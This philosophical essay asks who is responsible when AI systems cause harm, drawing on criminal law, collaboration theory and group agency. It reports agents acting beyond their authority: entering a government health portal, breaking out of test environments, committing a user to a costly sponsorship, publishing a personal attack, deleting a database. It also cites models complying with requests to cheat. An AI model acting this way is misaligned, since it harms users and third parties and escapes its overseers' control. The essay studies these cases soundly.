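In cases of *misuse*, a person wants to cause a harm and uses an AI system to do it. These are the easiest cases, and criminal law has long had a doctrine for very similar ones. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) explains it in discussing work by the legal scholar Neha Jain. Grace wants to kill her husband, so she mixes poison into sugar and asks their ten-year-old son to put sugar in his father's tea. The boy is an *innocent agent*, someone who carries out a crime without being responsible for it, perhaps because of youth,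 ignorance or mental illness. Grace is guilty of the killing even though her son put the poison in the tea.

An AI system that cannot be responsible for anything seems to fit the same role. If so, the argument for a responsibility gap fails for misuse, because the user's responsibility doesn't depend on the system being responsible.

The comparison is imperfect because Grace's son has no idea that he is poisoning anyone, while an AI agent told to break into bank accounts may well represent what it is doing as a break-in. The agent is innocent only because it lacks the capacities of a moral agent, like a small child who knows the word "poison" but not why poisoning people is wrong. The user is no less responsible, since exploiting someone who cannot understand the wrong is no better than deceiving someone who could.

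Grace also chose the victim and the method herself, whereas an AI agent may choose either. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes older hacking tools as passive instruments of the operator's intent. The paper argues that AI agents are different because nobody can list in advance what they will do, what the effects will be or who will be able to use them. It mentions a July 2026 operation that used ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. This was the first documented case in which a language model carried out the whole operation. The paper argues that moral responsibility becomes diffuse when people use such agents.

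Toolmakers may be less responsible for an attack when the agent chooses the method, but it is hard to see why the extortionist would be. Someone who wants a ransom from a hospital and gets one has achieved what they intended, whichever security flaw the agent exploited. Similarly, people who pay a burglar are no less responsible for the burglary if they let him choose between the door and the window. Requiring the user's approval doesn't protect anyone in this case because, as Happe and colleagues point out, a malicious user can approve the attack.

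When a user's intention is general, the system's choice of victim makes little difference to his responsibility. If he asks an agent to take the savings of any pensioner who falls for a fake email, he intends some pensioner to lose her savings, and the agent only chooses which one. But an agent can also harm somebody the user never meant to harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook 2026) describes an old English case in which a man named Saunders tried to kill his wife with a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and, not knowing it was poisoned, gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child. Lawyers call this *transferred malice*, and it seems morally right too, because Saunders meant to kill a person and did, even though it was not the person he intended.

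An agent may commit a different wrong from the one the user wanted. Krook writes that the user is generally liable for a larger crime of the same kind if he foresaw it as possible, like a robber who knows that his accomplice has a knife. English law has been less strict since 2016, when the UK Supreme Court ruled in *R v Jogee* that foreseeing an accomplice's crime is only evidence of intending to assist it. Krook thinks the user would escape liability for an unrelated and unforeseen crime.

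Suppose a thief's AI agent empties an account, as he asked, and then publishes the customers' medical records to distract the bank. He didn't intend the publication and perhaps didn't foresee it, so innocent agency doesn't cover it. He may still deserve more blame for it than an honest user whose agent also published medical records. The honest user could say that the task was worth some risk, but nothing could justify the thief's task.

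In Krook's most novel case, the innocent agents are people. A user gets an AI agent to plan a terrorist attack, and it hires one stranger to buy fertiliser, another to buy a backpack, and others to rent storage space and get tickets to a sports event. Each errand is legal, and no stranger knows about the others. The user may not know about the errands either, but he is the only person who intends the attack, and none of the strangers is to blame for it.

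### Misalignment: when nobody wanted the harmful step

*Misalignment*, as a moral category, covers cases in which a system takes a harmful step that no person wanted. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. One agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health scheme, and reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI has apologised for the breach and for how it responded.

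Nothing in these accounts suggests that anybody at OpenAI wanted an agent to enter the portal. If an employee had told it to, we would call the same break-in misuse. Misuse and misalignment therefore differ in what people wanted, and investigators might be unable to distinguish them using only a record of the agent's actions.

Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, writes that nobody is quite sure who is liable when no human told the agent to break in. Krook argues that under present criminal law, nobody is. In his example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and is horrified when, within weeks, it is running an illegal pyramid scheme. Krook reasons that the user did not intend the crime, the developer did not foresee it and the agent cannot be liable. He wants new offences to close this responsibility gap.

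Even if that is right about the law, the moral conclusion doesn't follow. The argument shows that nobody deserves the blame due to someone who set out to run a pyramid scheme, but people can still be to blame for running a risk or for failing to consider one. And if the user discovers the scheme and lets it run for another month because it is profitable, he intends that month's fraud, whatever he wanted at the start.

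The Medicare case may also involve fault without intention. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use only and did not have the safeguards of public products. Somebody presumably decided that, and whether the decision was reckless depends on what they knew about the model. Someone who sees a warning sign, understands it and carries on is reckless, but missing the sign is at most negligent. OpenAI's report on a later breach, of the AI company Hugging Face, shows why it can be hard to settle which happened. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI both missed and failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments.

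Everyone agrees that a reckless person recognises a risk and disregards it, but Danaher describes two disagreements about what else recklessness requires. The first is whether the person must also think the risk is substantial, or whether others can make that judgement. Military commanders, for example, may see a risk as routine when it would appal most civilians. The second is whether the person must have had the specific harm in mind, or only harm of a general type. Probably nobody at OpenAI was thinking about Australian health statistics, but some people there may well have known that an agent in training could get into systems it should not have had access to.

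### Vague instructions

In some cases between misuse and misalignment, a person would welcome some wrongdoing but never asks for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied such cases in a series of experiments, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the main task, participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported each result. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on up to six, so they could earn more by lying.

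In the first study, 597 people took part. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the rest instructed a simple program to report for them. The program took instructions in one of three ways:

- *Rules.* The participant wrote down what the program should report for each number. To cheat, she had to enter something like "if the die shows two, report six".
- *Training data.* She chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. One set was honest, one cheated sometimes and one reported nothing but sixes.
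- *A goal.* She set a dial with seven positions that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How the participant reported | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| Through rules | 75% |
| Through training data | 50% |
| Through a goal | 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a dial lets them get dishonest reports without telling the program to lie. The researchers had not expected honesty to fall even when people wrote rules, because writing a dishonest rule is about as blatant as lying.

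Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so people who set the dial at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. The 15% figure therefore does not show that the other 85% had all decided to cheat. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported, so the overall pattern does not depend on these categories.

The game is also simpler than most delegation. The die has already landed, so lying is the only way to increase the profit. Anyone who turned the dial to "maximize profit" and thought about it briefly knew that the program would lie, which puts her at least on a level with the shop owner who knew that her competitor's site would go down. A business that tells an agent to increase profits is different, because the agent can do so honestly in many ways. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-hailing algorithms that were set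 to maximize profit and urged drivers to move to create artificial surge prices. A manager who set that goal might have hoped for such tricks, suspected them or never thought of them.

People who instruct an AI system in ordinary language can be as vague as they like, but this did not lead to the same widespread dishonesty. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human delegate and for an AI system. They classified about 25% of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked the AI system to cheat more than they asked the human to. Independent readers put the figure at 40%, mainly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. The readers may have been too suspicious, or some writers may have avoided noticing what they were asking for. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant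 who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

The human and AI delegates differed far more than the instructions they received. Köbis and colleagues paid human delegates to follow their instructions, yet only about 25% to 40% complied when told to cheat as much as possible, across the die game and a second game about evading tax. The four language models, from 2023 and 2024, complied with about 95% of such requests in the die game and 60% in the tax game, though newer models may behave differently. A person who delegates to a compliant machine therefore avoids resistance that a human assistant might offer. The assistant may refuse a dishonest request, or ask what a hint means. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) discusses designing agents to obey human laws, which would restore some of that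 resistance.

A person can also bring about wrongdoing without giving any instruction, by choosing a delegate that is likely to commit it. In a supplementary study, participants could select a human or machine delegate based on its past reports. They preferred dishonest delegates of both kinds and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

To judge how much blame a person deserves for a vague instruction, it helps to imagine that the system had stopped to ask, "This will mean lying to people. Shall I go ahead?" The user in Krook's story would have said no, and been grateful for the question. Another user would have been annoyed, because he wanted the money and preferred not to know where it came from. That is wilful ignorance, and it seems nearly as bad as knowledge, since he avoids knowing only to keep his excuse. It can be hard to tell the two users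 apart, because both may have typed exactly the same words.

### Risky agents without intentions

Difficulties of proof like this are one reason to stop looking for intentions when a person has acted through an AI system. The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin give another. Much of the law makes liability depend on intention, and they hold that present AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do. If the law stayed the same, people might escape liability by letting a program do what would be an offence if they did it themselves.

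They propose to treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions and to judge them by *objective standards*, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would do, regardless of what anyone was thinking. Where a law requires intention, courts should presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The standards apply to the people and companies that design, train, host or use the program, which is never itself liable. They argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

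Ayres and Balkin apply their approach to defamation. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Suppose a language model invents a list of crimes for a politician. Ayres and Balkin think the court should ask whether the model's designers took reasonable care over training data, filters and testing, much as it would with a defective product, because it makes no sense to ask whether the model was malicious. A human who publishes the list is still subject to the ordinary rules, and she acts with actual malice if she wrote her prompt to get something defamatory whether or not it was true.

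Ayres and Balkin argue that when the law requires a guilty state of mind, it does so mostly to protect liberty. For example, speakers who could be liable for any unreasonable mistake would keep quiet about things the public needs to hear. A program has no liberty to protect and does not fear being sued, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend the protection to it.

However, the people behind the program can fear being sued. A developer liable for every unreasonable falsehood about a politician may train its model to say nothing about politicians. Ayres and Balkin address a related worry about the rights of listeners. They reply that the law generally gives no extra protection to a false statement just because somebody wanted to hear it. That is correct, but a cautious model would also withhold true statements, which is the worry here.

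Gervais and Nay have a different objection. They think anyone who flatly denies intentions to AI systems underestimates how far the law already departs from people's actual mental states. A court may enforce the sale of a farm even though the seller says he was joking, and a company can be guilty of a crime although it has no mind. They would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and then attribute it to the person or company the system acts for. In practice the two proposals are close, since Ayres and Balkin also allow courts to ascribe intentions, and both proposals ultimately hold people responsible.

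An objective standard has an advantage when instructions are vague, because a court would not need to find out what someone was thinking when she turned the dial to "maximize profit". It could ask whether a reasonable person would have set that goal without forbidding the program to lie, so she would gain nothing by being vague. What counts as reasonable care with a risky system is a large question.

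But this account of liability cannot replace a judgement of blame. Suppose two developers release the same untested agent, which then damages a competitor's systems. One was in a hurry, and the other hoped for the damage. Both fell equally short of reasonable care, so they are equally liable under an objective standard, but the one who hoped for the damage did something much worse. A court's presumption that an agent "intended" a harm may be a good way to make its owner pay, but it doesn't show whether the owner is a bad person or a careless one.

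### Whether responsibility can depend on intention alone

Intention clearly affects how serious a wrong is, and it can also make up for a lack of control. Suppose an AI agent has a one in a hundred chance of getting into a hospital's network and shutting down its booking system. An extortionist who launches it for that purpose and succeeds is fully to blame for the shutdown, even though success was unlikely. A security tester hired by the hospital who runs the same agent with every reasonable precaution may not be to blame at all if it causes the same shutdown, although the tester had just as much control over the outcome.

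A person can be responsible for harm they didn't intend. The hospital manager who left patient records open to an agent would be to blame if it deleted them, even though he didn't want it to.

Intending a harm is also not enough by itself to make a person responsible for it. Suppose a man tells an agent to wipe a rival's database and it refuses, but the rival's own agent happens to wipe it that night. The man is to blame for trying, but not for the loss. Requiring that he also help cause the harm doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose his agent refuses but looks up the rival's website to see who owns it, and that visit happens to trigger a fault that wipes the data. He wanted the loss and helped to cause it, but it still seems wrong to say that he destroyed the database on purpose.

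His intention is not enough, because no person or system carried out his plan. An intention makes someone responsible for a harm as an intended harm only if the harm comes about because the system acts on that intention. This also explains why it rarely matters that an agent picks its own method. If a user asks an agent to wipe a database and it exploits a flaw he has never heard of to do so, it is still doing what he asked. If it wipes the database by accident, it isn't acting on his request, even though the result is the one he wanted.

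Intention therefore remains a very good basis for assigning responsibility for misuse, even as AI systems become more autonomous. A more capable agent lets a malicious person cause more harm with fewer instructions. Intention never identified anyone responsible in cases of misalignment, and these cases could become more common if agents choose more of their own goals. An agent that finds its own tasks might do serious harm even if nobody wanted anything in particular from it.

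## Acting together: whether the person and the system are partners

People who do something together can be responsible for steps that only one of them took. If two men plan a bank robbery and one waits in the car, he shares the blame for the money his partner takes. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) proposes that people and machines also act together, and that this explains why a person is responsible when a machine does harm. If this is right, a person could be responsible for a step by the machine that they neither chose nor wanted.

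Nyholm argues against the claim that a system's agency undermines human responsibility for the harm it does. He points out that unpredictability alone doesn't undermine responsibility. Someone who knowingly uses a dangerous machine run by a randomising program is responsible for what it does, even though nobody can predict or fully control it. To put human responsibility in doubt, a machine would have to be an agent that acts independently of people. Nyholm accepts that many machines are agents but denies that they act independently.

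### Nyholm's ladder of agency

Nyholm distinguishes four kinds of agency, each more demanding than the one before:

- *Basic agency* is the pursuit of goals on the basis of representations. Philip Pettit's example is a robot that roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
- *Principled agency* also follows rules about how to pursue the goal, as a footballer tries to score without handling the ball.
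- *Supervised and deferential agency* takes place under an authority, such as a referee, who can stop the agent or take over.
- *Responsible agency* includes the ability to understand criticism of what one does, and to defend or change one's conduct in response.

An automated car drives to its destination using its sensors and an internal model of its surroundings, and it obeys traffic rules. The person inside can overrule it, as can the engineers who monitor and update it. So the car has supervised agency, but it lacks responsible agency because it can't discuss the reasons for what it does. A small child is in much the same position, though the child can pursue many more kinds of goals.

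In Nyholm's view, whether a supervised activity is collaborative depends on who set its goal. A child who plays with its toys while a parent watches is acting on its own, because playing was the child's idea. If the parent tells the child to rake leaves and watches to make sure the job is done properly, the two are gardening together, even if the child does most of the work. Passengers, designers and lawmakers set an automated car's goals, such as going to buy groceries or obeying traffic law, and some of them supervise how the car pursues those goals. Nyholm therefore concludes that the car's agency is collaborative. He also holds that a car, unlike a small child, cannot act independently at all.

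### Who is responsible in Nyholm's cases

The partner who does most of the work need not be the responsible one. Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does nearly everything, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. We blame the adult, who initiated the robbery, manages it and is the only moral agent involved.

Nyholm finds the same pattern in two crashes from 2016. In February a Google test car hit a bus in California, and Google admitted some responsibility. In May a Tesla in autopilot mode failed to detect a truck and crashed into it, killing the man in the car. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks Tesla's answer fits when the person in the car is supervising it and would take over when necessary, because that person is then responsible. Google's answer fits when the makers monitor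 the car and keep updating it until it drives the way they want, because they are then the main responsible parties.

Nyholm treats military robots similarly. An officer who sets a robot's goals, and would stop using it if it failed to achieve them, is responsible for what it does. If engineers also keep adjusting the robot to suit the officers, they are supervising it too, and the remaining question is which of these people is most responsible. Nyholm allows that there might be a real responsibility gap if a robot appeared out of thin air and joined a battle, or if people could no longer control a robot.

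To find the responsible people, he suggests asking:

1. Who is supervising and controlling the machine?
2. Who can start it, take over from it or at least stop it?
3. Whose preferences does it follow in the way it operates?
4. Who is best placed to observe what it does?
5. Who understands, at least in outline, how it works?

He adds that ownership and people's roles also matter. At PocketOS, the answers point to several parties. Crane started the agent and was best placed to watch it. The agent followed his wishes about the task, but also standing instructions from Cursor. Anthropic presumably understood the model far better than Crane did.

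### Whether supervision amounts to acting together

In 2020, a critic of Nyholm accepted that current machines have supervised agency and agreed with him about who is responsible. The critic denied only that supervised agency is a way of acting together.

Two friends who go for a walk together are doing something different from two strangers who happen to walk side by side. Philosophers of action generally explain the difference by saying that the friends have a *shared intention*, but they disagree about what that is. The philosopher Michael Bratman offers one of the less demanding accounts, which makes it Nyholm's best hope. Suppose Maya and Tom intend to paint a house together. On Bratman's account, this requires that:

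1. Maya intends that they paint the house, and so does Tom.
2. Each intends that they do it because of both these intentions, and by way of subplans that mesh.
3. All this is common knowledge between them, so each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Subplans mesh if there is a way to carry them all out. If Maya plans to paint the whole house red and Tom plans to paint it all blue, their subplans don't mesh. If Maya cares only about the colour and Tom cares only about the price, their subplans probably do mesh.

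A passenger in an automated car may intend only to use the car to get home. The car, if it intends anything, may intend only to reach a certain address. Neither then intends that they drive home together, so Bratman's first condition fails, and so do the other two, which refer back to it. Yet the passenger set the car's goal and can take over, and the car does everything she wants from it. A machine can therefore have supervised agency without acting together with its supervisor.

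The example doesn't rule out a machine sharing an intention with a person. The critic left that possibility open, but thought most systems wouldn't share intentions, since they can provide a service without doing so.

Other accounts of shared intention help Nyholm even less. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who share an intention are committed to each other. If Maya wanders off with half the house unpainted, Tom is entitled to complain, because she owed him her part of the work. Gilbert doesn't regard this obligation as a moral one, but it resembles one because people who break it are open to criticism. Only an agent with the capacities of a moral agent could have such an obligation, so the car could not have one.

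John Searle thinks that each participant in a joint action must have a "we-intention", which has the form "we intend to paint the house" and does not reduce to individual intentions. He also takes we-intentions to be a biological phenomenon, which rules out machines. Nyholm could drop the biological requirement, but if we-intentions can't be analyzed further, he would have no informative way to tell whether a car had one.

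Nyholm could object that Bratman describes equals, whereas a person and a machine form a hierarchy. Scott Shapiro has extended Bratman's account to cover hierarchies. The person in charge intends the subordinate to adopt her orders as subplans and to revise his other subplans to fit. The subordinate intends to do so, and both know this. A car might do something similar when a passenger changes the destination. But Shapiro's extension changes only how the subplans come to mesh. Both parties must still intend that they do the thing together, and a passenger can change a car's destination without either of them intending that. Shapiro himself prefers a weaker account, but it still requires the participants to accept a shared plan.

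### Authority without a shared intention

Nyholm could drop the requirement of shared intention and use "collaboration" for any work that one party starts and supervises and another carries out. Engineers already use the word loosely. Nyholm quotes a 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board that recommends "coordination and collaboration of humans and machines", presumably without meaning that machines share anyone's intentions. His own summary also fits this broader use, because he writes that people are responsible for what robots do because they initiate, supervise and manage the work.

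This would let us keep the word, but it would have some odd results. A prisoner who digs a ditch at gunpoint pursues a goal the guard set, under the guard's supervision, but we wouldn't ordinarily say that they are digging it together. If a child has the idea of building a tower and asks her father to help, they build it together even though nobody gave the child a goal. Nyholm doesn't discuss such cases, but they suggest that who set the goal is a poor guide to whether two agents are acting together.

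A more serious problem is that collaboration would no longer explain why anyone is responsible. Suppose the child in the bank robbery thinks it is a game and doesn't know that the adult wants money. They no longer share an intention to rob the bank, but the adult is just as much to blame. If the adult had neither started the robbery nor had any authority over the child, we would probably blame the adult much less. Initiation and authority therefore seem to explain the adult's responsibility, and both are forms of control or supervision. The critic's own explanation is that the adult uses the child as an instrument.

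Among adults, acting together explains some responsibility that supervision and control don't. A getaway driver doesn't supervise his partner or control what happens in the vault, but he is responsible for the theft because it was part of what they both set out to do. His partner also takes a share of the blame. A machine that isn't a moral agent can't take any, so the person can't share the blame with it, even if we call it a partner.

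### Language-model agents that plan with their users

An agent built on a language model looks much more like a partner than the cars Nyholm was writing about, which could not discuss their route. The agent can write out a plan, change it when the user objects and report which steps are left.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, compares such agents with Bratman's conditions for *shared cooperative activity*. In Yao's version, the participants must intend the joint activity, make plans that rely on each other's contributions, respond to each other as they act, stay committed, and know all this about one another. Yao finds that AI agents imitate some of this by adjusting to feedback, breaking the user's goal into steps and keeping track of a task over a long exchange. But Yao denies that they form shared intentions, have real commitments or take part in common knowledge, and calls the result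 a "functional illusion" of shared activity. The illusion is dangerous because users who believe in it supervise less.

One of Yao's cases comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or roughly $31,000. When Heyneman told the organisers that he couldn't afford this, they threatened to keep him out, and attending eventually cost him almost 4,000 euros. He and the agent were in some sense working towards the same goal, but he had never accepted a plan that included the sponsorship. Yao argues that a general request like his should not authorise a five-figure payment, and that whoever built or deployed the agent may be liable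 for letting it make such a commitment without asking.

A functionalist could resist Yao's rather quick denial that these systems have shared intentions. If a state counts as an intention because of its causal role, we can ask what role an intention that *we* do something would play. Suppose a programmer and an agent agree that she will write the tests and it will write the code. An agent that intended that they finish the program together would leave the tests to her, help if she got stuck, and check with her before changing the division of work, whereas one that intended only that the program be finished would write her tests too if that was faster. A plan that both can read and edit would also provide something like common knowledge. Neither Nyholm nor Yao proposes this test, but an agent that passed it would come much closer to meeting Bratman's conditions than the car does.

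Coordination doesn't require a shared intention, so it would be easy to count an agent as a partner too readily. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which nobody had told the agents that other agents existed. They had access to a store of notes, which their instructions described as for their own convenience. When a list showed an agent an entry that another agent had written, it went on to read another agent's work in 213 of 215 test worlds in one version of the experiment and 280 of 286 in the other. The agents succeeded jointly only through this store. The paper stresses that these results don't establish any intention to coordinate.

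An agent's statements about its plans are also weak evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an argument that a model's words can refer to things in the world because the model uses a mapping between its internal states and those things. Even if the argument is correct, the model may not use the mapping intentionally. The paper finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality, or the kinds of agency, that people attribute to them. So an agent might write "we'll fix the login problem first" without intending that anyone do anything together.

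The user must also meet Bratman's conditions. Many people who give an agent a task just want it done, and would be just as happy if the problem went away by itself. They are in the same position as the passenger, however sophisticated the agent is.

If a user and an agent did share an intention, their shared plan would connect the user to the steps it contains. But if she read the plan and approved a step, she already intends that step, and calling the agent her partner adds little. The question of a responsibility gap usually arises over steps she never saw.

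Yao's discussion of another case from 2026 illustrates this. A software maintainer rejected code from an autonomous agent, which reportedly responded by writing and publishing a personal attack on the maintainer. The operator had given the agent broad freedom to find bugs, propose changes and blog about its work, and had not reviewed the post. Yao recommends classifying each harmful step separately, because an incident can begin as ordinary delegation and then depart from anything the user asked for. Even if the operator and the agent shared a plan to fix bugs, the attack was not part of it. Similarly, Crane had not accepted any plan that included deleting the live database.

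Human partners sometimes share the blame when one of them goes further than they agreed. For example, a robber who knew his accomplice had a knife may share the blame if the accomplice uses it. But his blame seems to depend on having foreseen the risk, and a person can foresee the risk from an AI system without being its partner.

### Several people with no joint project

Even if people and machines act together, this may not settle which person is responsible. Nyholm describes an owner who sends her self-driving car to the grocery store, while the manufacturer determines how it drives there. He thinks the car collaborates with both, and accepts that it is hard to say who is responsible for what.

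Another critic argues that this problem is more serious than Nyholm admits. The owner and the manufacturer pursue separate goals, and neither commands the other. If the car crashes on the way to the store, it is unclear whether to blame the owner who chose the destination or the people behind the navigation software. Nyholm's questions may not help, because one person may be able to stop the car, another to update it and a third to observe it, while the car follows a fourth person's preferences.

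Even after we identify all these people, we still have to divide responsibility among them. The critic doubts that their small shares of blame will always add up to as much as the harm seems to warrant. The result could be what Danaher calls a *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone but nobody is a suitable target. Tracing a car crash to particular people is even harder because the car's parts and software often come from networks of companies with no clear hierarchy.

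Some of this is only uncertainty about who is responsible for what, not a responsibility gap. But the critic is right that collaborating with the machine doesn't connect the people to each other. Officers and engineers who develop a military robot together share a project, which may make each partly responsible for what the others contribute. Crane shared no such project with Railway's engineers. He was a customer, and their separate decisions about the token combined only when the agent used it.

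### Whether the group itself is responsible

Some philosophers look for responsibility in the group as a whole. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed responsibility gap for AI is one of two older problems. In one, many people each contribute a little to a harm, and in the other, a collective is itself the responsible agent.

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) defends the view that some organisations are agents in their own right. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by attributing goals and beliefs to it. If they can't explain it any other way, List thinks we have a provisional reason to believe that the firm really is an agent. His example of why this matters is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy throughout, but the courts held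 no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Holding the company itself responsible could have made up for this shortfall.

List proposes three conditions for an agent to be fit to be held responsible. It must meet versions of the knowledge and control conditions, and it must be able to make moral judgements about its options and act on them. A company can do the latter through, for example, an ethics committee and a compliance department. List thinks AI systems could in principle meet all three conditions, though those that existed when he wrote did not.

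That is a parallel between companies and machines, and it doesn't imply that a person and a machine form a group agent. List says that joint action is not enough to create a group agent. Workers who go on strike may share an intention, but each remains a separate agent. So even if Nyholm were right about collaboration, the passenger and her car would not form a further agent that we could blame.

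Others doubt that the parallel holds. *Intelligent Machines, Collectives, and Moral Responsibility* (Courtenage 2024) argues that designers determine the beliefs and desires on which a machine acts, so the machine is like a person under covert manipulation. Collectives are an exception because they depend on human members. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä 2019) argues that no product of engineering can have the autonomy that responsibility requires. These arguments are less convincing if designers only loosely influence a system's goals. Courtenage accepts this for future machines, and it may already be true of language models, whose developers train them without choosing each goal.

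In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox considers groups with both people and AI agents as members. A company like Boeing can plausibly grasp that it has acted wrongly because the people in it can. If AI agents took over many of their jobs, the remaining people might still supply that moral grasp. But Storrs-Fox holds that a group is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply its moral grasp to that action, which requires people to play the right part in bringing it about. If they don't, the group might be no more culpable than a dog that dirties a carpet.

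Storrs-Fox argues that the human members may not form a group of their own that we could blame instead. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, have no goals as a group, and they wouldn't acquire any if AI agents replaced all their right-handed colleagues.

Crane and his coding agent were hardly a group agent, since we can explain everything they did without supposing a third agent made up of the two. PocketOS, the company, is a better candidate. On Storrs-Fox's condition, its culpability for the deletion would depend on whether people there could apply their moral judgement to it. They couldn't during the nine seconds, but they could when they decided what the coding agent could access. Treating the company as the agent therefore leaves open the earlier question of when someone must have had control.

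Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, brings group agency into the debate over autonomous weapons. However, collective responsibility may be of limited use in closing the responsibility gap. Some models of it don't fit the way people use AI, and even a model that fits may not remove the problems that arise when no individual is responsible. For instance, relatives of the soldiers killed in Sparrow's example might not be satisfied with blaming a defence ministry.

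Replying to later work by Taylor, Wood (2024) argues that in almost all military cases, at least one person is plainly responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. Wood (2025) similarly argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can keep control and responsibility if they use autonomous systems to extend their own will.

Armed forces usually do have someone who gave the order, so Wood's reply is a good reason not to turn to groups too early. But it does not support a claim as broad as "everything that follows". The commander who launches Himmelreich's drone is answerable for taking the risk, but the two sides disagree about whether she is to blame for these particular deaths. Wood's reply is also harder to apply to a company where employees began using a coding agent one by one and nobody decided to deploy it. If no individual there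 did much wrong, but the company had no procedure for deciding what such agents could access, the company may be the most suitable party to blame.

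## Using the system as an instrument and imposing its risks

When a police dog bites a passer-by, we ask how well the trainer prepared it, what the handler knew about its temper, and why it was off the lead, not whether the dog and its handler shared an intention. The critic who rejected Nyholm's idea of partnership in 2020 thinks we should ask the same questions about AI systems. On this view, people are responsible for a system's harm because they used it as an *instrument*, a means to their own ends, or supplied it for others to use, and in doing so failed to take proper care over its risks.

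On this view, the fact that the instrument is an agent doesn't excuse its user. People use horses for travel, cattle for ploughing and cats for catching mice. These animals are minimal agents that choose many of their own actions, yet nobody thinks a horse's agency excuses a careless rider. The critic argues that present AI systems don't differ from working animals in any way that would excuse their users. At least one regulator seems to agree. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

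### What makers and users owe

People already accept detailed norms for working animals. The critic sketches how they would carry over to AI systems, roughly as follows.

| Norm | What makers owe | What users owe |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Train the system well enough for its intended job | Use it only for jobs its training covers |
| Information | Tell users about the remaining risks | Find out about those risks |
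| Control | Give users reasonable control over the system | Make no changes that increase the risk |
| Due care | Check the system and add safety measures | Keep it from harming bystanders |

The view allows for degrees of responsibility, because someone can break one of these norms slightly or several badly. The critic thinks the norms should be stricter for AI than for animals, because developers have more control over how a system turns out than breeders do, and users can control a system and assess its risks better than they can with a dog. The point about users is doubtful for today's agents, since dog handlers can draw on thousands of years of experience, while the user of a coding agent may be working with a model released last month.

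At PocketOS, Crane gave the agent the kind of job it was meant for, but in a place where it could find a powerful token. He is like a handler who leaves a dog in a yard without checking the gate. Railway supplied PocketOS with another instrument, the token, so it had a duty to tell its customers what the token could do, even though it neither made nor used the agent.

The critic accepts that these norms derive from more general considerations, such as how much control people have and how bad the outcome might be. But two cases in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller 2015) suggest that using someone matters to responsibility in addition to control and knowledge. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler, James Bulger, in Britain. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen the murder, Simpson and Müller think, nobody was fully responsible for it. But they have no doubt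 that Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, is responsible for killings by the children his men abducted. The children in both cases fall short of full moral agency, but Kony had them armed and sent out for his own purposes, and the parents did nothing like that.

Simpson and Müller also reply to Sparrow's comparison of autonomous weapons with child soldiers. They argue that if a person or system is almost competent to do a task, that does not excuse whoever hands the task over. It is negligent to let a learner drive alone, however close she is to passing her test.

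### Whether animals are a good model

If a horse breaks away from its owner and wrecks a farmers' market, the owner usually has to pay, either for carelessness or regardless of fault. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are robots like animals?* (2019) discusses a proposal to treat the owners of semi-autonomous machines the same way, and an objection from Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio. They agree that manufacturers and owners should not escape liability, but think the comparison with animals is misleading because people design every part of a robot and know completely how its circuits work, whereas an animal comes from nature and its owner only trains it. They would treat robots as somewhat unpredictable manufactured products.

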